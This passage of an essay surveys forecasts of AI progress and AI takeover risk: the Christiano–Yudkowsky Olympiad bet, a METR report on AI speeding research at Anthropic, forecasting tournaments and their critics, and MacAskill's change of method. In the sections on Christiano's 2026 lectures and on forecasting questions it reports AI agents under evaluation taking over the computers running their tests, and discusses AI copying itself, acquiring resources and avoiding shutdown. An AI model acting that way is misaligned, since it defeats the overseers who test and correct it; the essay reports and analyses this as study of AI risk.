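Christiano objected that Yudkowsky kept saying recent advances had surprised his opponents, although he had not predicted anything different himself. The complaint is fair, because if a theory allows almost any course of events before the threshold, those events can't count as evidence for it, even if the threshold is real. Yudkowsky did commit himself on one point. He said that trillions of dollars in AI research spending and revenue sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. The boom in data centres has since moved the world closer to Christiano's picture, though the sums are still smaller than that.

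### The Olympiad forecast

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students attempt six problems over two days. In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky found that they disagreed about how likely an AI was to win a gold medal by 2025. Christiano first put the chance below 4 per cent, then raised it to 8 per cent after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky spent less time on the question and put the chance at 16 per cent or higher.

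In early 2022, Christiano set out the terms of the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI had to reach gold at the International Math Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits, and had to be built before that year's contest. He separately gave a 4 per cent chance that it would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky's forecast was looser, requiring only that the technical capability exist by the end of 2025, so an AI built in autumn 2025 might have satisfied his version but not Christiano's. When users of a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, asked about this, Christiano said he hoped both the bet and the market would use the stricter wording.

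Some readers thought both numbers were too low. One estimated the chance at 30 per cent, based on intuition, and another believed that most people working in deep learning would give a figure above 16 per cent. A former juror for a harder contest expected software to solve most geometry problems once someone had turned the text into algebra. With a favourable set of problems, an AI might then win gold without being able to solve anything like the hardest one.

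In July 2024 AI reached the silver-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. Christiano had said in advance that a silver would not change his views and that Yudkowsky should get no credit for one. A year later OpenAI announced a gold-level result. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that an experimental model worked on the 2025 problems under the same rules as human contestants, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Wei added that OpenAI had not relied on methods designed narrowly for the task. The model solved five of the six problems. Google also reached gold that month. The prediction market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

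Christiano had worked out beforehand how much credit each of them should get. Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so he gets log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have got log₂(0.92/0.84), about an eighth of a bit. Taken literally, one bit means that someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight. A reader thought this was much too strong, since neither had put much effort into the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano basically agreed that people should not double their trust. Yudkowsky also thought gold was unlikely, at 16 per cent, as did the forecasters in a 2022 tournament that included the same question.

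One resolved question is even weaker evidence about takeoff. Christiano pointed out that machine theorem-proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, had attracted little investment, and had little economic value. His theory that progress is smooth in crowded, profitable fields therefore made no clear prediction about it. He had still said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a fast takeoff from about 30 to 50 per cent, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 per cent. He would update somewhat less if the AI could not solve the hardest problem. AI went from silver to gold in a year, which was quick for someone who expected it to pass slowly through the human range on many tasks, but silver was still an intermediate stage.

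Christiano's mistake is also a poor example of relying on base rates. He had looked at actual Olympiad problems and judged that the hardest ones would be very difficult for machines. Looking at the problems had raised his estimate, but not by enough.

### METR's report from inside Anthropic

In November 2026 many people shortened their timelines after METR reported on AI research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR staff had worked there from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data, unreleased models and employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that the models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration.

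Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's overall estimate that progress was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. Researchers mainly used the models as assistants and still did the most important work themselves. Anthropic employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

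METR also warned that its index could exaggerate the real improvement, because it consists of tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

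The result surprised people who follow the field closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Someone looking only at released models could still argue that the rate had not changed apart from one jump. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold that its safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration".

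Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, soon revised their forecasts. As Zvi recounts, Eli Lifland's median date for an AI that could take over AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027. Every forecaster in the group now thought such a system would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. METR's report influenced them most, though they also used other evidence. Kokotajlo had thought an acceleration like the one METR found had about a 4 per cent chance of happening.

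In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes the trend behind such forecasts. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. METR and Naam studied different companies and used different measures, so both could be right, but his objection weakens the inference from better benchmark scores to AI that does research alone.

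METR's findings also bear on the 2021 debate. Christiano had predicted that people and AI together would at some point make progress twice as fast, and METR found roughly that speedup, though at only one company. When he raised the idea of AI doing all AI research, Yudkowsky said it sounded like something that would happen after the end of the world. Partial automation came first, as Christiano had expected. But his prediction about world output is now more doubtful, because output has not come close to doubling in four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and the economy then doubled within a year, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition.

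### Christiano's 2026 warning

Christiano gave three public talks in November 2026 in the Hinton Lectures, a series hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. By then he had led safety work at the US government's main AI agency and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In the published lectures, Christiano and Wiblin describe the chance of an AI takeover as something like a coin flip if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. Christiano hoped the actual risk was much lower, because he did not expect developers to do quite that. But he still called the risk exceptionally high under realistic policies, and thought developers should probably slow down.

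In April 2023 Christiano had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, made up of 15 per cent for takeover by AI that humans build and 7 per cent for a later takeover by AI that other AI systems build. He also gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future, by any route, within ten years of building powerful AI. The 22 per cent was a best guess that allowed for whatever precautions people would take, while the coin-flip estimate assumes the fastest and easiest route, so comparing the two directly would exaggerate how far his view of the danger has changed.

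His timelines have changed more clearly. In early 2022 he gave transformative AI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2040. By November 2026, as Zvi (2026) reports from a podcast interview, he gave superintelligence about a one in three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slowed down. He put the risk of humans losing control during that year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent.

Christiano said on the podcast that his most obvious mistake had been underestimating the speed of progress. The recent developments that had moved him most were how well AI systems were doing at research in computer science and mathematics, and what METR and Anthropic had reported about the pace of AI development. In the lectures he also discussed an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. He thought it had unfolded almost as an attempt to take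 over the world would, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles or want full control. Zvi expects many people to reject the further claim that a similar incident with more capable AI could become impossible to recover from.

All this looks more like new evidence than a new method. As in 2021, Christiano estimated how much AI was speeding up research and asked what would follow if that continued. Zvi remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano describes a world close to the one he might have described in 2016. Christiano also told his lecture audience that he had no quantitative model or reference class for calculating the risk of takeover, so any figure was a subjective opinion. The AI Futures Project likewise put new measurements into the kind of forecast it was already making.

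Trust may have mattered as well. Zvi thought many people should have changed their minds months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already said that AI was speeding up their work. Those who waited for METR may have been right to want an independent check on companies with products to sell, but a more detailed model of the technology would not have settled whom to believe. Yudkowsky's account of self-improvement could not have given them a date either, because he had declined to say how fast the earlier stages would go. If Naam is right that AI is improving much more slowly at real research than on benchmarks, forecasters using the same methods will have to move their dates back again.

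## Forecasting tournaments that put experts and superforecasters together

The disputes described so far were mostly between a few prominent people, who each chose the cases and arguments they found strongest. In 2022, Philip Tetlock and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more controlled approach, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, they asked 169 people about threats to humanity and rewarded them for persuading one another. About half were superforecasters, who had earned that title for their forecasts on short-range questions of the kind that suit an outside view. If forecasting style explains low estimates of AI risk, the superforecasters should have given low estimates. They did, but it is harder to establish whether their style was the reason.

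### The 2022 tournament

Tetlock's team recruited participants partly through the Effective Altruism Forum. Its notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered questions about AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war, covering periods from under three years to more than thirty. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part. The experts specialised in different threats, and only about 30 AI specialists answered the main AI questions.

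Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. Each team wrote up its members' main arguments, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they used *reciprocal scoring* for forecasts about years after 2030. Under this method, participants also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored highest. This gives people a reason to take distant questions seriously, but it directly measures only how well they can predict other people's opinions.

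The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar published the median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
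| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Both definitions count deaths, so unlike Carlsmith's estimate, they don't cover a takeover that leaves most people alive but powerless. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 from all threats combined at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. Some effective altruists have since cited the tournament's medians to argue against claims that an AI catastrophe is nearly certain.

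Different AGI timelines explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

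The teams also disagreed about whether an AI could kill everyone even if it tried. Sceptics wrote that the logistics would be extremely hard, that millions of people live in remote places an AI would have little reason to attack, and that humans would defend themselves. Others listed engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and pointed out that only one attempt would have to succeed. The sceptics made a reference-class argument when they cited the poor record of past AI forecasts, but most of their points were about how extinction would have to happen. They were modelling the danger to some extent, though less thoroughly than the specialists would have liked.

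Both groups took AI risk seriously enough to give it the largest share when the organisers asked how to spend an extra $10,000 or assign 100 new researchers. The superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when they had to divide $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet working on any of these threats.

### Doubts about the numbers

Very small probabilities are hard to elicit. Readers of the Institute's announcement noticed that in its survey of the public, people who answered in odds put the chance of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An Institute employee replied that the wording probably affected experts and superforecasters less, but admitted that the team had not spent much time on the problem. Even a much weaker effect could greatly change a median of 0.38 per cent.

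The expert group was also unusual. About 42 per cent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. One reader suspected that experts willing to spend months debating human extinction with strangers are more open than their colleagues to unusual ideas, including the idea that AI might cause it.

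Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of the risk of human extinction caused by AI by 2100. The median was 0.088 per cent for the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24 per cent for the top fifth of AI experts. But these groups had only 16 and 5 members, and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another's answers. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts together, so their high scores may reflect familiarity with each other's views more than good judgement.

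Few people changed their minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence carefully. They suggest that participants were instead looking for confirmation, and did so more freely on distant questions because nobody could soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range, and overestimated how worried others were. The first finding is ambiguous, because someone who shares Yudkowsky's view that little will happen until shortly before the end would give the same pattern of forecasts.

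Scott Alexander offered a simpler explanation. He thought many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Some participants had similar complaints. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. Another thought comment threads were a poor way to discuss such a complicated subject and wanted calls instead.

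### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the Institute gave a smaller group more time to discuss only AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, because people who disagreed worked together to find out why. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts, whom staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism had recommended. Open Philanthropy also paid for the project. Over eight weeks participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

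Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end.

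Persuasion accounted for little of even that small change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. The study appeared in the journal Risk Analysis as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

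The researchers considered four explanations for the gap, beginning with Alexander's suspicion that people had not engaged with the arguments. They found moderate evidence against it, since each group could summarise the other's position well. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director saw no sign that a thousand hours would have produced agreement where 50 to 100 had not. But a reader of the Institute's summary of the project noticed that the concerned group began its account of its own view with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, and that the sceptics' account of that view left this claim out. Soares had made the same argument against Carlsmith, so the sceptics may have overlooked one of the main reasons for high estimates.

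### Looking for evidence by 2030

Another possible reason the groups disagreed about the risk of catastrophe by 2100 was that they expected different things in the next few years. To test this, participants proposed questions that would have answers by 2030 and estimated how each answer would change their probability of catastrophe.

Such estimates are consistent only if a forecaster's present probability equals the average of the probabilities they would hold after each answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant at 25 per cent who sees a 20 per cent chance that a reassuring event will occur. If it does, the estimate falls to 6.2 per cent, and if it does not, the estimate rises to 29.7 per cent. The weighted average is 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7, which is 25. For at least half of each group, the researchers found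 a question at least 5 to 10 per cent as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen.

One of the best questions for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the answer would narrow the gap by roughly 5 per cent on average, from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. Karger explained that the sceptics put the chance of this finding at only about 1 per cent. If it happened, they would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent. If it did not, they would need to lower it only to about 0.09 per cent to be consistent, so they expected the answer to change their estimate very little.

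The sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views. The 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents took over the computers running their evaluation comes closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023, but the original forecasting question still requires an independent body to reach a broader conclusion about what AI can do.

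Many questions that mattered to one group did not matter much to the other. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research. A war between major powers would also have changed their views, perhaps because governments at war would invest heavily in AI. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and evidence of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes, although they are often discussed.

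One highly informative question for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely because participants would take such a change as a sign of important new evidence, though simple deference could also explain it. Either way, both groups expected the opinions of people they trusted to influence them.

### A thousand years and two starting points

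The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably surpass humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90 per cent, and the concerned group at 88. The researchers also asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10. The sceptics put the chance of at least one at 30 per cent, and the concerned group at 40.

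Karger concludes that much of the disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the other group's was 2045. But the thousand-year question covers a longer period than the original one and includes milder outcomes. If a 30 per cent risk were spread evenly over a thousand years, about 2.7 per cent would fall before 2100, more than twenty times the sceptics' estimate of existential catastrophe. The sceptics must have expected most of the danger to come later, or to stop short of extinction and permanent collapse. The researchers could not fully explain why sceptics expected highly capable AI this century yet thought humans would stay in charge for another 350 years. Some sceptics pointed to physical tasks and a long list of jobs that would still need people.

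Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences that went beyond AI. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so rapid extinction is unlikely. The concerned group started from what has often happened when a more intelligent species arrives, as when humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. Both groups were using reference classes, much like those Hanson and Yudkowsky had exchanged years earlier. They differed more clearly in how much they trusted theory. The concerned participants gave weight to arguments with several logical steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for forecasting.

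Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about how to interpret this. One asked whether the concerned group also trusted long arguments on other subjects, because trusting them only on AI would be special pleading. A second thought the difference might follow from the positions people were defending, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point out that it never has. A third accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever has to make them. He thought an argument was probably too weak if it didn't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records.

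These results give Yudkowsky's explanation some support, because the people with very low estimates did rely on precedent and distrust theory. However, most of them were superforecasters. The experts whom Open Philanthropy's staff and other effective altruists had recommended gave high estimates, with a median four to five times Carlsmith's original 5 per cent. The researchers had chosen participants for their strong views, so this group does not represent effective altruists in general, but its estimates are still hard to reconcile with the theory that habits of thought at Open Philanthropy lead to low ones.

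### Scoring the short-range forecasts

The argument from good forecasting records depends on whether people who forecast well on other subjects also forecast well on AI. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

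| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad, Christiano's 8 per cent was close to the experts' figure, and Yudkowsky's 16 per cent was higher than either group's. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' on each question and multiplying the four results gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. This greatly overstates their advantage because the questions are not independent. Language models improved much faster than people expected in 2022, and that one surprise accounts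 for most of what happened on all four.

The superforecasters also greatly underestimated the cost of the largest training run, which they put far below Cotra's forecast. This error probably reflects the same surprise, since companies spent more because the models kept improving.

Outside AI, the experts were too optimistic about technology, and by more than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. But across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18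 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance.

Two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the typical participant. The Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. Extending trends was among the methods Kokotajlo had found people calling the outside view, and here it did at least as well as the typical participant did with months of effort. But we can't learn much from these questions about who would recognise a real break with the past, because predicting no change scored well on them.

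The researchers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust, but they found no significant correlation between accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and beliefs about any of the long-term risks. So far, therefore, neither the superforecasters' general record nor the experts' better results on AI benchmarks gives much reason to prefer that group's estimate, which was 0.38 per cent for the superforecasters and 3 per cent for the experts. One reader of the 2023 announcement noted that several forecasters with outstanding recent records, including the group Samotsvety, put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster did. He admitted that the sample was tiny and that he might have noticed the pattern because he agreed with them.

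More questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance, and the experts gave it 9 per cent.

### Newer panels

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, through which it asks 339 specialists in computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy for forecasts about once a month. Unlike a single tournament, repeated surveys let researchers see who changes their mind and when.

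Tetlock is also involved in a project that uses AI systems as forecasters. The economist Tim Harford described it in the Financial Times in September 2026. The project estimates the chance of AI-caused disasters of many sizes, from a thousand deaths to the deaths of a tenth of humanity, because smaller disasters may happen often enough for people to learn something from them about larger ones. The AI forecasters put the chance of the largest disasters at under 0.5 per cent by 2030 and under 5 per cent by 2050. Harford doubts that exchanging such figures helps anyone decide how to regulate AI, and wonders whether it has become a way to avoid the subject.

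### Unfamiliar ideas and one-sided arguments

Several people have tried to explain the disagreement without appealing to inside and outside views. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people working or studying in machine learning and found that those least worried about AI knew least about AI safety. For example, 63 per cent had never heard of, or knew only the name of, instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. People who saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that humans could always switch it off and that others exaggerated the risk, while those who expected it to act more like an independent agent tended to reject both claims.

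The survey cannot show that learning the concepts would change anyone's mind. Some people may ignore the literature because they already find its conclusions implausible. Only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the few safety researchers came from an AI safety fellowship. The safety researchers also knew slightly less than the other respondents about difficult topics in ordinary machine learning. The adversarial collaboration is a better test, and its result counts against this explanation. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could summarise most of the arguments, but they changed their forecasts by only 0.02 of a percentage point.

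Nuño Sempere, a forecaster with Samotsvety, thinks the arguments about AI risk give a distorted picture. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, he writes that a small, intelligent community has spent years developing the case for AI doom, while nobody has worked as hard on the case against. People who find the idea absurd usually do something else. He quotes a colleague who compares this with religious apologetics, where believers write most of the literature and have a ready answer to every common objection. A newcomer who weighs the published arguments fairly may therefore find the case for doom much stronger, even if it isn't.

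Sempere also distrusts some of the concepts. He recalls that the early arguments were about systems quite unlike modern neural networks, and he is unsure which of the old worries still apply. He accepts that an arbitrarily powerful AI would be dangerous but doubts that much follows from this about the next few decades, when the dangers may first appear in weaker forms. He felt social pressure to accept that Carlsmith's six-step method was biased, but he would rather leave some probability on the other explanation, that doom requires several things to happen.

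Sempere's selection argument is a good reason to discount the feeling that one side has won the debate, though it doesn't show by how much. His own final estimate was about 10 per cent, far below the near-certainty he was criticising but about 80 times the sceptics' median in the adversarial collaboration. The tournaments partly corrected the imbalance he describes by paying doubters to stay and argue. If the case against AI doom had been weak only for lack of effort, two months of paid work by superforecasters might have produced arguments that changed the views of the concerned group. Most of what did change that group's views came from outside the discussion, though two months is short compared with the years the other side has had.

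### Whether any method gives usable numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject forecasts of existential risk from AI as a basis for policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic: from past cases, from a theory, or as a personal judgement. When they reissued the essay in October 2026, they wrote in a preface that the newer estimates were no more rigorous.

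Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past cases can't be used to estimate the risk of extinction by AI because none resembles it closely enough. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from other drivers in the same city, and choosing different drivers might change the estimate by a fifth. Tetlock has argued that even a country leaving the euro belongs to useful classes of past events, such as failed negotiations. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinct animals, the Industrial Revolution and fatal accidents are not evidence of whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory can partly replace past cases for asteroid impacts, but an asteroid is a purely physical system, and nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they think seems more authoritative than it is once someone writes it as a percentage.

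Narayanan and Kapoor's first objection is close to Yudkowsky's own complaint about reference classes. Their second, that nobody had a model of AI good enough to replace reference classes, counts against him. If they are right, leading effective altruists did not pass up a better method when they chose the outside view, because none existed. The tournaments provide some support for this. Months of discussion did not bring the estimates together, short-range accuracy did not show whom to believe, and the public's answers changed a millionfold with the wording of the question.

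Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to estimates of extinction risk as research, and Narayanan advises the Institute's expert panel and values its work. They object when a government uses such estimates to impose burdens on people, for instance by restricting the release of open AI models, because it owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept. Karger argues in defence that officials already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them. A government's choice to restrict open models or leave them alone depends on an assumption about whether the danger is large enough to matter. Publishing the numbers at least lets others see and dispute such assumptions, even if nobody can yet show which are right.

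## MacAskill's case against near-certain catastrophe

William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, has used both methods that Yudkowsky contrasts. In 2019 he argued from a very general prior that people should doubt they live at an exceptionally important time. By 2025 he thought such reasoning had been worse at predicting events than detailed models of technology, and he had shifted his research to preparing for human-level AI. Yet when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that September, MacAskill reviewed it critically and still thought an AI takeover was far less likely than they did.

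### The odds against living at the hinge of history

MacAskill asked in 2019 whether the present is the "hinge of history", the most influential time there will ever be. He used "influence" to mean roughly how much good a person can do with a given amount of money or effort at that time. If later centuries will offer better opportunities, altruists should consider saving their money until then.

MacAskill started from a prior that ignores everything particular about the present. If civilisation lasts for *N* centuries and nothing distinguishes one from another, each has a 1/*N* chance of being the most influential. A civilisation that lasts a million years has 10,000 centuries, so ours would have a 1 in 10,000 chance. Evidence can overcome a prior that low, but it has to be strong. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*,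 which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Moving from odds of 1 to 9,999 to odds of 1 to 9, a 10 per cent chance, requires a likelihood ratio of 1,111. He did not think the usual arguments for the importance of the present were nearly that strong.

Toby Ord, who had founded Giving What We Can with MacAskill, replied that the prior should favour early centuries. A generation that settles humanity's future, by causing extinction or making its institutions permanent, leaves later generations little to influence. Laplace's rule of succession is one standard prior that favours early centuries in this way. It gives an event that has not happened in *n* trials a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) on the next one. Farming began about 100 centuries ago, so if nothing has settled the future since then, the rule gives this century about a 1 in 102 chance of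 doing so, however long the future turns out to be.

| Prior | Chance for this century | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances over 10 million centuries | 0.00001% | 1.1 million |
| Equal chances over 10,000 centuries | 0.01% | 1,111 |
| Laplace's rule, 2,000 centuries since early humans | 0.05% | 222 |
| Laplace's rule, 100 centuries since farming began | 1% | 11 |

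With the last of these priors, fairly ordinary evidence would make the claim plausible. Ord's approach seems better because it uses our knowledge that we live early in any long future. But the prior still depends on where we start counting, which the rule doesn't determine. Starting from the first humans instead of the first farmers lowers the prior twentyfold.

MacAskill's prior also depends on how long civilisation will last, which is part of what people disagree about. Suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent chance that civilisation ends this century, after about 101 centuries, and a 90 per cent chance that it lasts for 10,000 centuries. The prior is 0.1 × 1/101 + 0.9 × 1/10,000, or about 0.11 per cent, eleven times the original 1 in 10,000. Anyone who starts with 1 in 10,000 has already assumed that early extinction is very unlikely.

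This is the clearest case of a leading effective altruist relying on an outside view, and it could by itself produce a low estimate of AI risk. A preventable AI takeover that permanently settled humanity's future would make the century in which it happened a strong candidate for the most influential one. Someone who held to a 1 in 10,000 chance that this century is the most influential would therefore have to think such a takeover very unlikely this century, even without considering how AI works.

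### Why MacAskill changed his method

MacAskill explained his change of mind in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He had earlier argued from the "outside view" that living at the crucial moment would be a remarkable coincidence, and that a century of steady technological progress would probably continue at about the same pace. He recalled writing that argument in 2017, and had since been informally comparing the outside view with the "inside view". He thought the inside view, as practised by certain people in his own community, had consistently done better.

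MacAskill's main example was the coronavirus. In January 2020, people who took the growth in cases seriously could see that normal life would have to be interrupted, because 100 cases become about 400,000 in two months if they double every five days. Anyone who extrapolated from the long record of normal life would have expected it to continue. MacAskill also cited forecasts of when vaccines would arrive, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI. Some of these forecasters had invested based on their views and beaten the market by a wide margin.

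MacAskill wished he had kept formal records, and without them it is hard to know how much his examples show. People remember striking successes, and he could identify the good forecasters only afterwards. Including Yudkowsky's early prediction of superhuman AI by 2020 would make the record less impressive. Several of the examples are also trend extrapolations, which many people call the outside view, so part of what he learned was which trends to extend. He acknowledged his reliance on extrapolation, saying that detailed reasoning often means extending a basic trend and accepting that broader trends will change as a result.

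He also thought the evidence about AI had improved greatly. By 2025 AI systems were doing fairly well on tests of machine-learning research, and researchers had measured rapid growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. Investment was growing so fast that AI was going from a tiny part of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. AI spending could rise from 0.1 to 10 per cent of the economy, for example, but another hundredfold increase would require ten times everything the economy now produces. This is a concrete reason to expect unusually fast progress in the next five or ten years, and it is the kind of evidence MacAskill had asked for in 2019.

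MacAskill now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He expected it to bring at least a century's worth of new technology within a decade, perhaps much more. To illustrate this, he imagined the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. Three months would separate the start of the Manhattan Project from the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last little more than a day, but politicians would still deliberate at their usual speed. He recommended slowing this acceleration. He also acknowledged that superforecasters did not share many of his views.

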